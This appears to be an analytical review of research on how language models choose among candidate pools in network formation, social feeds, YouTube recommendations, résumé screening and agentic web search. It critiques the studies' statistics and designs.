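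Some of the log-likelihoods are also impossible under the described design. The *log-likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to the actual picks. For a chooser who picks at random, Overgoor and colleagues give it as minus the logarithm of the pool size, summed over all choices. With 2,000 choices among sixteen candidates (fifteen plus the removed friend), this is −2,000 × ln(16), or about −5,545. A fitted logit can always match this value by setting every coefficient to zero, so the best fit can't have a lower log-likelihood.

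One fit for Chicago has a log-likelihood of −8,157, about as bad as guessing among 59 candidates. With sixteen candidates, there would have to be at least 2,942 choices for that figure to be no worse than chance. Claude's fit for uniform pools at Chicago is also worse than chance. The figures would make sense if there were more choices or longer lists than described. Otherwise, the optimization failed or the numbers are wrong.

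In the additional GPT-4 results, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made the picks at Caltech and Swarthmore harder to predict, and the log-likelihood fell by about a tenth. At Chicago, however, the log-likelihood rose from −3,444 to −2,033, even though the coefficient on similarity shrank. The most likely explanation for the rise is that the Chicago fit at 1.5 used fewer choices.

### The standard errors

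The printed standard errors look too small. Papachristou and Yuan describe calculating them by inverting the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, then dividing by the number of choices N and taking the square root.

Bierlaire, in *Output of the estimation*, also calculates standard errors from the second derivatives of the log-likelihood. But the log-likelihood is a sum over all the choices, so its curvature already grows with N. Dividing by N is correct only if the curvature is averaged per choice, as in Bastin's formula. If the code followed the written description, the true standard errors are √N times the reported ones, or 28 times at Caltech, 41 times at Swarthmore and 45 times for 2,000 choices at Chicago.

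One result from a test with 100 candidates fits this explanation well. In the company network, the coefficient on similarity is −0.23 with a printed standard error of 0.008. That puts it 29 standard errors from zero, but the table doesn't mark it as significant. The log-likelihood implies at least 600 choices, so the corrected error would be about 0.20 or more, and the coefficient would not be significant.

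Other results don't fit this correction. In the same test, the coefficient on the number of connections at Swarthmore is 0.15, with a printed standard error of 0.005 and two stars for significance at the 1 percent level. The printed standard error would justify three stars, and the corrected one would justify none. Another possible cause is the optimization method, L-BFGS-B, which keeps only a rough approximation of the Hessian. If the standard errors came from that approximation, they could be wrong by varying amounts.

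GPT-4's results at different temperatures are another reason to distrust the printed errors. At Swarthmore, its coefficient on the number of connections was 0.18 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.26 at 1.0 and 0.19 at 1.5, with printed errors of 0.002 to 0.004. There is no obvious reason for a real effect to rise and then fall as temperature increases, so the coefficients probably vary by chance much more than the printed errors imply.

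The correction would make differences between pools less certain. It would raise the printed standard error of GPT-4's similarity coefficient at Caltech from 0.02 to 0.55. If the standard errors for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were also 0.55 in each kind of pool, the standard error of a difference between pools would be 0.78. Llama 3's increase of 1.70 would then be just large enough to be significant, while GPT-3.5's decrease of 0.57 could easily be due to chance. Similar decreases in three other networks make GPT-3.5's more convincing, but the size of any single change remains uncertain.

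### Longer lists

Papachristou and Yuan also tested GPT-4.1 mini with pools of 50 and 100 candidates. These are its coefficients on similarity:

| Network | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 2.74 | 3.23 |
| Swarthmore | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| Chicago | 2.04 | 2.66 |
| Andorra | 6.32 | 6.72 |
| Company | −0.84 | −0.23 |

They describe the results as robust to larger candidate sets, which is fair for the main direction, since similarity has the largest coefficient in the colleges and Andorra and a negative one in the company. The full order they report for most cases (similarity, then shared connections, then number of connections) appears in six of the ten fits. At Caltech, the number of connections ranks slightly ahead of shared connections. In the company, shared connections have by far the largest coefficient, at 1.53 and 1.58, whereas with five candidates the four models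 mostly favored people with many connections.

The strength of the preference is less robust. Doubling the number of candidates on the list raised the similarity coefficient by 13 to 30 percent in the colleges, although a correctly specified logit should give the same coefficients for lists of any length. The increase could be a context effect or chance, or the logarithm could be the wrong curve.

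The comparison with shorter lists is weaker still, because GPT-4.1 mini was not one of the four models in the main experiment. In Andorra, for example, the effect of shared connections was negative for all four models but positive for GPT-4.1 mini with both longer lists. Either the model or the length of the list could explain the difference.

### The resulting networks

The picks also changed the networks slightly. Features of the whole network, such as the distribution of connections, mostly stayed the same, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The new links made up at most 5 percent of each network, so they could hardly have changed those features much.

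The table in Papachristou and Yuan's preprint doesn't support their report that filtered pools caused even fewer changes than uniform ones. For each model and network, it compares four network properties before and after the model's choices. At the 5 percent level, 13 of the 80 tests are significant for uniform pools and 15 for filtered ones. For local clustering, which measures how often a person's contacts know each other, the counts are six and eight.

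The table also shows an unexplained difference in the number of new links. At Chicago, the new links from each model's picks made up about 1 percent of the network with uniform pools, but only 0.3 percent (Llama 3) to 0.9 percent with filtered pools. The filtered runs may have included fewer choices, or the models may have declined to choose more often, which the prompt allowed. More of the picks may also have restored a removed friendship or duplicated another pick. If the filtered runs included fewer choices, their coefficients are less certain than the uniform ones.

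### The comparison with people

Papachristou and Yuan also compared the models with people. About 100 adults chose a friend from three invented profiles, and a similar number chose a colleague. The language models then faced the same choices. The models' coefficients had the same order as the people's in both settings, and the total variation distance between the models' and people's choice probabilities was usually below 0.10 and always below 0.32.

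This test used only random profiles, so it can't show whether people and models also agree on filtered ones. The profiles were also unlike most real candidates. Each candidate had a random number of friends from 0 to 1,000, and a random number of those, from none to all, were shared with the participant. The average candidate therefore had about 250 friends in common with the participant.

In the company version, the survey coded a manager as 1 and a coworker as 0, so the negative coefficient, taken literally, would mean that employees preferred coworkers to managers. But the researchers interpret it as a preference for people in a different role. They may have reversed the coding before the analysis.

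### When the models build the network

When language models build a simulated network from nothing, the pool of candidates can shape the whole network. In one simulation, Papachristou and Yuan added 200 members one at a time, and each newcomer saw everyone who had already joined. All the models favored members with many connections. The networks differed noticeably when newcomers saw only the number of connections each member had, instead of a list of those connections, so the information shown about each candidate also matters.

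Showing only part of the network would probably have changed the result again. Suppose every newcomer links to the most popular member on the list. If the list includes everyone, one member soon gets all the new links. If it contains fifteen random members of a network of 200, the most popular member appears on only 7.5 percent of lists, so the links spread over many more people.

A list that favors prominent members has the opposite effect. If members are listed with probability proportional to their number of connections, a newcomer who picks from the list at random will still connect more often to popular members. The network will grow as if the model had a preferential attachment coefficient of about 1, even though its true coefficient is zero. Simulations that limit what each agent sees should therefore report the length of the list and the rule used to fill it, as well as the network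 that formed.

### Repeating the experiment

The four models in the main comparison date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind current models. The three newer models behaved more consistently across pools than GPT-3.5, which is some reason to expect the same of current models. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and Claude's results at Swarthmore show that a stronger model can still change its order between pools.

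Repeating the experiments would not take long. The instructions for the public code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Supplementary Code and Data for "Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs"*, give a running time of four to five hours per experiment with GPT-4 on an ordinary laptop. Refitting the original choices would take even less time and no new calls to a language model, and it would settle most of the questions about the existing tables.

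## What studies of feeds, hiring and search can and cannot show

Papachristou and Yuan tested the same models in both random and recommender-filtered pools. Most studies of feeds, hiring and search use only one kind of pool, so how far their findings extend depends on which candidates were in it and which features could vary among them.

### Polarizing posts on three platforms

The Twitter/X study that found a nine-point gap in favor of left-leaning authors also covered Bluesky and Reddit. Pagan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash pick ten posts from each random pool of 100, drawn from a sample of 5,000 posts per platform. The models picked 54,000 posts out of the 540,000 they were shown (54 combinations of platform, model and prompt, with 100 pools of 100 posts each), although the paper reports 540,000 selections.

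A classifier scored each post for polarization, from 0 to 1. The picked posts had a higher average score than the pool on all three platforms. Pagan and colleagues describe the effect as strongest on Twitter/X, but whether it is depends on the scale used.

| Platform | Pool average (standard deviation) | Rise among the picks | Rise in standard deviations | Rise as a share of the room left below 1 | Factor by which the odds rise |
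|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter/X | 0.45 (0.41) | 0.199 | 0.49 | 36% | 2.3 |
| Bluesky | 0.80 (0.32) | 0.095 | 0.30 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Reddit | 0.82 (0.30) | 0.103 | 0.34 | 57% | 2.6 |

Twitter/X ranks first in raw points and in standard deviations, but last when the increase is measured as a share of the largest possible increase. If all ten picks had a perfect score, the average would rise by 0.55 on Twitter/X and by only 0.18 on Reddit. The last column treats the average score as the share of polarizing posts and compares the odds among the picks with the odds in the pool. This approximation is rough, but it is the closest of these measures to what a preference coefficient measures, and it gives similar values for all three platforms.

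The raw rise still measures how much more polarizing a feed would become if a model picked from posts like these, but it isn't good evidence that the models treat Twitter/X differently.

News and social concerns also made up a smaller share of posts on Twitter/X (45 percent) than on Bluesky (78 percent) or Reddit (82 percent). When the prompt was only "Rank these posts," that share rose by 35 percentage points on Twitter/X and by about 15 on the other two. If news posts tend to be more polarizing than posts about sports or daily life, part of the apparent preference for polarization is a preference for news. That part would mostly disappear in the feed of someone who follows only political accounts, because nearly every post would be about news. Random pools can't show how much of the apparent preference for polarization would remain in such a feed.

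### Why two studies disagree about right-leaning authors

The political gap in the April study is based on fewer people than a reader might assume from the number of picks. The Twitter/X posts came from 279 authors, and the published percentages are consistent with 50 of them being left-leaning and 121 right-leaning. Drawing more pools from the same posts doesn't add authors, so a few prolific accounts could strongly influence the result. The gap also depended heavily on the prompt. It was about 17 points with a prompt for posts that would provoke debate, and it vanished with a prompt for posts likely to be popular.

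A later study, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), has much better information about who wrote the posts. It used 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had reported their ideology, age, race and other attributes in a survey. The researchers sorted the posts by date and divided them into 100 pools of 100, so the posts in each pool came from about the same time. They used the same pools for every model, prompt and level of information.

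Each model picked ten posts per pool, and the analysis used a version of the conditional logit that allows several picks. The probability of a set of ten is the product of its posts' weights, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible set of ten. A pool of 100 has about 17 trillion such sets, so the software uses a shortcut to compute the sum.

When the models saw only the text of the posts, left-leaning authors had a gap of +3.8 points and right-leaning authors a gap of +2.6. The gap for centrists was −4.9. In the April study, right-leaning authors had a gap of −4.2. The change of pool might seem to explain the reversal, but a lot else changed too:

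| | April study | Survey study |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 279 | 1,000 |
| Source of the political labels | Two language models, from posts and profile bios | The authors' own survey answers |
| Authors without a label | 36.6% | none |
| Authors labeled center-left, center or center-right | 2.2% | 69.2% |
| Pools | Random draws from 5,000 posts | 100 fixed pools, each from one period |
| Gemini version | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
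| Comparison group | The whole pool | Posts the model saw but didn't pick |

The reversal can't be due to the choice of comparison group. The picks are a tenth of each pool, so measuring the gap against the whole pool instead of the remaining posts makes it exactly nine tenths as large, which would change +2.6 to +2.3 but leave the sign the same.

The labels could explain much of the difference between the two studies. Few people in the April study had a centrist label, so its "right-leaning" group probably includes people who would call themselves center-right. In the survey study, center-right authors had a gap of −2.4, and combining them with right-leaning authors gives +0.2. The gaps for the five ideological groups must add up to zero, so the gap was about +0.9 for center-left authors and about +4.7 for the whole left side. With the groups combined, both studies show a clear advantage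 for the left but not for the right.

That still leaves a difference between −4.2 and roughly zero, which could come from the authors, the labels, the Gemini version or the pools. The researchers could easily test the pools alone by shuffling the same 10,000 posts into random pools, regardless of date, and running the same models again.

### How content turns into a gap between groups

The survey study is more informative about why some groups gain. After Pagan and colleagues added topic, length, tone and similar features to the logit regression, the previously significant coefficients on author attributes shrank by a median of 33 percent, and about a third lost significance. The preference for left-leaning authors remained significant for all three models, but the preference for right-leaning authors remained significant for none.

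Age is the clearest case. Authors aged 65 and over had a gap of +3.5 points, although the models weren't given anyone's age. News and social concerns were the topic of 49 percent of their posts, compared with 15 percent of posts by authors aged 18 to 24. If, as a rough approximation from the fitted coefficients, a news post has 2.6 times the weight of any other post, this difference in topic alone would raise authors aged 65 and over from 18 percent of the posts to 20.6 percent of the picks, a rise of 2.6 points. The observed gap on the same scale was about 3.2 points.

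So most of the age gap may depend on having news and other topics in the same pool. In a feed of only news, the models' same preference for news could not favor older authors. A recommender that mixed in posts about daily life could bring the gap back.

The effect of likes in these pools may also not carry over to pools filtered for engagement. When the models could see likes and retweets, the average number of likes on the posts they picked rose from 2.8 to 7.8. But at least half the posts in these pools had no likes. A recommender that selects for engagement would remove many of those, so the models would be choosing among posts with many likes and posts with even more.

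Pagan and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can favor some groups even when it isn't told who wrote the posts. They are weaker evidence about which groups would gain on a real platform. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that other candidate pools could change the patterns they found, and the surveyed users were older and more centrist than Twitter/X users in general.

### Topic and partisanship in YouTube's sidebar

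In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on pools that YouTube's recommender had already filtered. They used the viewing histories of American adults, which automated accounts had replayed, recording the top 30 sidebar recommendations after each video. The researchers gave the model summaries of ten consecutive videos from a history and of the 30 recommendations that followed, and asked it to rank the recommendations by how well they matched the history.

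They kept 9,848 such sessions with enough political content and focused on the 5,965 with right-leaning histories, which came from 76 people. They measured each ranking by its AUC, which here is the chance that a random video of one type ranks above a random one of the other type. An AUC of 0.5 favors neither type. The table includes a simpler program that ranks videos by *embeddings*, which are numerical summaries of their content.

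| Ranking | Same topic as the history | Same political lean as the history | Conspiratorial or extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embeddings | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

All three language models moved videos with the same lean up the list, and two of them also moved up conspiratorial and extremist videos. That last label is unreliable, since human reviewers agreed with only 62 percent of the classifier's flags. Unlike the selection gap, the AUC doesn't change just because the sidebar contains more videos of one type.

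YouTube's 0.50 for political lean describes only the order of the 30 videos in the sidebar. YouTube may already have favored right-leaning videos when it chose those 30 from its whole catalog, and this measure would not detect that.

When Ghasemian and colleagues kept the same pools but asked the models to include diverse viewpoints and avoid promoting conspiratorial or extremist videos, the AUC for lean fell to between 0.41 and 0.46, and the AUC for conspiratorial and extremist videos fell to between 0.24 and 0.43. The preference for congenial videos therefore comes largely from the instruction to match the history.

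### What happens when topic and lean conflict

In the real sidebars, videos on the same topic as the history often share its political lean, so the ranking can't show whether the model ranks by topic or by lean. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore built artificial pools that separated topic from lean.

In one experiment, the history consisted of either strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing videos on a single topic. The pool contained videos on the same topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the same side. Each cell gives the AUC for the same lean, then for the same topic.

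| History | Embeddings | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, left | 0.31, 1.00 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.38, 0.93 |
| Abortion, right | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.29, 0.91 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.96 |
| Immigration, left | 0.33, 0.98 | 0.40, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.99 | 0.28, 0.97 |
| Immigration, right | 0.39, 0.87 | 0.42, 0.71 | 0.32, 0.96 | 0.42, 0.77 |
| Elections, left | 0.37, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.46, 0.63 | 0.51, 0.54 |
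| Elections, right | 0.40, 0.88 | 0.63, 0.39 | 0.59, 0.46 | 0.66, 0.33 |

For abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos by topic, even though this put videos from the opposing side at the top. For elections, they mostly favored videos from the same side.

The pools were also not as clean as the design suggests. If every video were either on the same topic from the opposite side or on another topic from the same side, the two AUCs would add up to 1. A topic AUC of 1.00 would then mean a lean AUC of 0, but the table has 0.31 and 0.35. Some videos must have fit neither description, or the labels used in the analysis must have differed from those used to build the pools. The direction of the results probably holds, but the exact values depend on what caused this mismatch.

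In another experiment, every video in the pool was on the same topic as the history, and only the political lean varied. This time, all the models favored videos that leaned the same way as the history. With strongly right-wing histories, the AUC for strongly right-wing videos was 0.52 to 0.78 on abortion, 0.80 to 0.89 on immigration and 0.76 to 0.84 on elections.

Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the models have no fixed preference between the two cues, and that the result depends on the topic and on what the pool contains. The first experiment's immigration results alone might suggest that political lean doesn't affect the models' choices, while the second experiment alone would suggest that it affects them a lot.

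A rule with fixed weights could produce the same contrast, however. Suppose sharing the history's topic adds 2 to a video's score and sharing its lean adds 1. In pools where topic and lean conflict, an opposing video on the same topic scores 2 and a friendly video on another topic scores 1, so the opposing video wins 73 percent of the time. When all the videos share the topic, a friendly one scores 3 and an opposing one 2, so the friendly one wins 73 percent of the time.

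This doesn't explain why elections came out differently from immigration when topic and lean conflicted. Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that election videos overlap with other topics, which makes the topic a weaker signal. Their embedding measurements don't support this, because average similarity to the history was the same for immigration and elections, at 0.54 for same-topic videos and 0.35 for other-topic videos. Language models may measure similarity differently, though. Fitting one conditional logit to all the artificial pools, with a graded measure of topical similarity instead of a yes/no label, would show whether a single rule can account for all three topics.

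Neither the sidebars nor the artificial pools are drawn uniformly from YouTube's catalog. In a uniform pool, most videos would be unrelated to the history, so a model would probably choose almost entirely by topic. It could then seem politically indifferent, but show a political preference once a filter limited the pool to videos on related topics.

### Résumés that a model wrote itself

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests whether a model favors applicants who used that same model to write their résumés. The study began with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were in wide use. Each model wrote a new summary paragraph from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the original.

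After controls for writing quality, the larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 percent, measured as the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. GPT-4o's bias of 82 percent means that it chose its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one 9 times. Because both summaries described the same person, only the wording could decide the choice, which makes this a clean test of whether wording matters.

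The researchers then simulated a shortlist. They entered five people from one occupation twice each, once with the human summary and once with the model's. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B chose four of the ten résumés. Xu and colleagues report that, across 24 occupations with 30 runs each, applicants who used the evaluating model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting.

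The size of this effect is unclear because "60 percent more likely" can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means that about 2.5 of the four places went to the model's versions and 1.5 to the human ones. But elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. If the 60 percent is a difference in the share of places, the split was 3.2 to 0.8. Under both readings, the model's versions got more places, and the effect was statistically significant in every occupation.

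The pool's design may also have affected the result, because it included two versions of every résumé, which an employer would rarely receive. To choose four different people, a model would have to pick one version of each résumé, which is close to the pairwise test where the bias was strongest. If the model rated the human version slightly lower, that version might also have acted as a decoy, like those in the hiring experiment by Valkanova and Yordanov. A pool of ten different people, with the model's summary used for five chosen at random, would avoid both problems.

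A portal's filter could widen or narrow the measured gap between AI-written and human-written summaries. Removing weak applicants leaves people with similar qualifications, so the model's picks would probably depend more on how the summaries are worded. But if the portal's scoring system also favors AI-written text, few human-written summaries would reach the model. The measured gap would then be small because most of the remaining summaries were AI-written, even though the filter had already removed most applicants who wrote their own.

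The mix of applicants has probably also changed since then, because many people now use AI to write their résumés. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries by different models, self-preference was weaker and less consistent. With quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percent, while GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek-V3's. If every applicant used AI, a study could therefore find little self-preference, or a general preference for one model's style.

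The two proposed remedies were also measured on pairs, so it is unclear how much either would help with a shortlist. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary lowered its bias from 82 to 61 percent, and having it vote with two small models lowered the bias to 30 percent.

### Preferred websites in live search results

AI agents that shop, book hotels or look for research papers usually choose from search results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests of these kinds, using live web searches. Each agent wrote its own query and received up to ten results.

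A website could get more picks because its pages are better or because they appear higher on the list. To control for page quality, Song and colleagues compared results on the same list that met the same requirements of the request, such as a price limit. To control for position, they showed each list in every rotated order. They then estimated a rating for each website, accounting for the websites it had competed against.

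All 12 models favored some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas. Every model favored Walmart, but only two favored Target. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. A website's score is the difference between its chance of selection and that of an average website in the results. For the four most common websites in each area, the median score was +15 points when a model significantly favored a website and −18 when it significantly avoided one.

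The agents' preferences for certain websites could outweigh the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one more requirement than the other and the agent picked only one. The agents picked the worse result 68 percent of the time when it came from a favored website and the better one came from an avoided website, 2 percent of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19 percent of the time when both websites were neutral.

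Part of that contrast may come from differences that the list of requirements misses. The researchers used the same runs to classify the websites, so a site with unusually helpful descriptions would count as favored, and its listings would beat others that met more requirements. The search engine could add to the problem, because a famous website may reach the top ten on reputation while a little-known one may need a very relevant page. The source and quality of a page could then be correlated in the search results in a way they are not on the web as a whole.

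Two further tests avoid most of these difficulties by changing only the source information in each result. Hiding the web addresses and website names lowered the scores of favored websites by an average of 5.8 points and raised those of avoided ones by 5.9. The agents therefore respond to the name, but much of the preference seems to come from other features of the results.

In the other test, the researchers took one result from a favored website and one from an avoided website and swapped their addresses and names. The same text did better under the favored name for all 12 models in all three areas, and the difference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 cases. For shopping, the advantage ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each pool had only two options, and they looked equally good, so the advantage could be smaller on a full page of results.

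Incomplete listings also contributed to the agents' preference for certain stores. When a request included a price limit and the listings gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favored store usually has low prices. Adding the same price to both listings lowered the favored store's share of picks in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. An agent that opened the product pages might therefore show a weaker preference than one that saw only search snippets.

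Live search makes the study more realistic but makes comparisons between agents less exact. Each agent wrote its own queries, so two agents with different scores may have chosen from different results. Giving every agent the same saved search results would show how much of the difference comes from the agents themselves. The scores also depend on which websites the search engine returned, because a score of zero represents the average website in those results.

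### When a pool changes the model

Song and colleagues also found that the options in past choices can create a real preference. They trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding the choice that better met the request. The products carried the names of two invented stores. When one store's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of the training pairs, the models later picked that store 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When it appeared on the better product in half the pairs, they picked that store about half the time.

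A company might train a model on choices from filtered lists. If the recommender lets in only the best products from one store and average products from another, the training data will link the first store with quality. The model could then favor that store even in a uniform pool, where the link doesn't exist. In that case the filter has changed the coefficients themselves, and correcting for the pool later won't undo the change.

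### Two explanations for a left-leaning selection of news

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (ICLR 2026) examines a similar question with controlled experiments. Twelve models from six companies chose among news stories, research papers and online stores with named sources. Several models had strong, predictable preferences for certain sources. These preferences could outweigh the content, and they persisted when the prompt told the models to avoid them.

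The paper attributes the left-leaning skew in models' news recommendations to greater trust in certain sources rather than to the content of the stories. That can't explain why left-leaning authors gained in the two Twitter/X studies, at least when the models were given only the text of the posts, without the authors' names.

The two findings are compatible because the pools contained different information. Models may treat some left-leaning outlets as reliable and also favor topics or a writing style more common among left-leaning users. Hiding the outlets' names would remove the first effect but not the second. A study of a news feed should therefore record whether the model was given each item's source, as well as how the items were selected for the pool.

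### What each pool supports

None of these studies gave the same model comparable uniform and filtered pools, so none can show how a recommender changes a preference. The claims in the table apply to the models and prompts tested.

| Study | Pool | Strongest claim the pool supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues, April study | Uniform: 100 random posts from 5,000 per platform | In a random mix of posts, the models tend to pick more polarizing ones, and on Twitter/X they favor the text of the left-leaning authors in the sample |
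| Pagan and colleagues, survey study | Unfiltered: 100 posts from the same period | A preference for certain content, especially news, changes which groups of authors gain visibility, even if the model knows nothing about them |
| Ghasemian and colleagues, real sidebars | Filtered: YouTube's 30 recommendations | For right-leaning viewers of political videos, asking a model to match the history moves congenial videos up the sidebar |
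| Ghasemian and colleagues, artificial pools | Built to separate topic from lean | The same model can appear to follow topic in one pool and political lean in another |
| Xu and colleagues | Built from pairs: five people, two résumés each | Three models favor their own summaries over older human-written ones when both versions compete |
| Song and colleagues | Filtered: up to ten live search results | Agents favor some websites among results that meet the same stated requirements, and the website's name is part of the reason |
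| *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* | Controlled choices with named sources | The name of a source can affect what several models choose, sometimes more than the content does |
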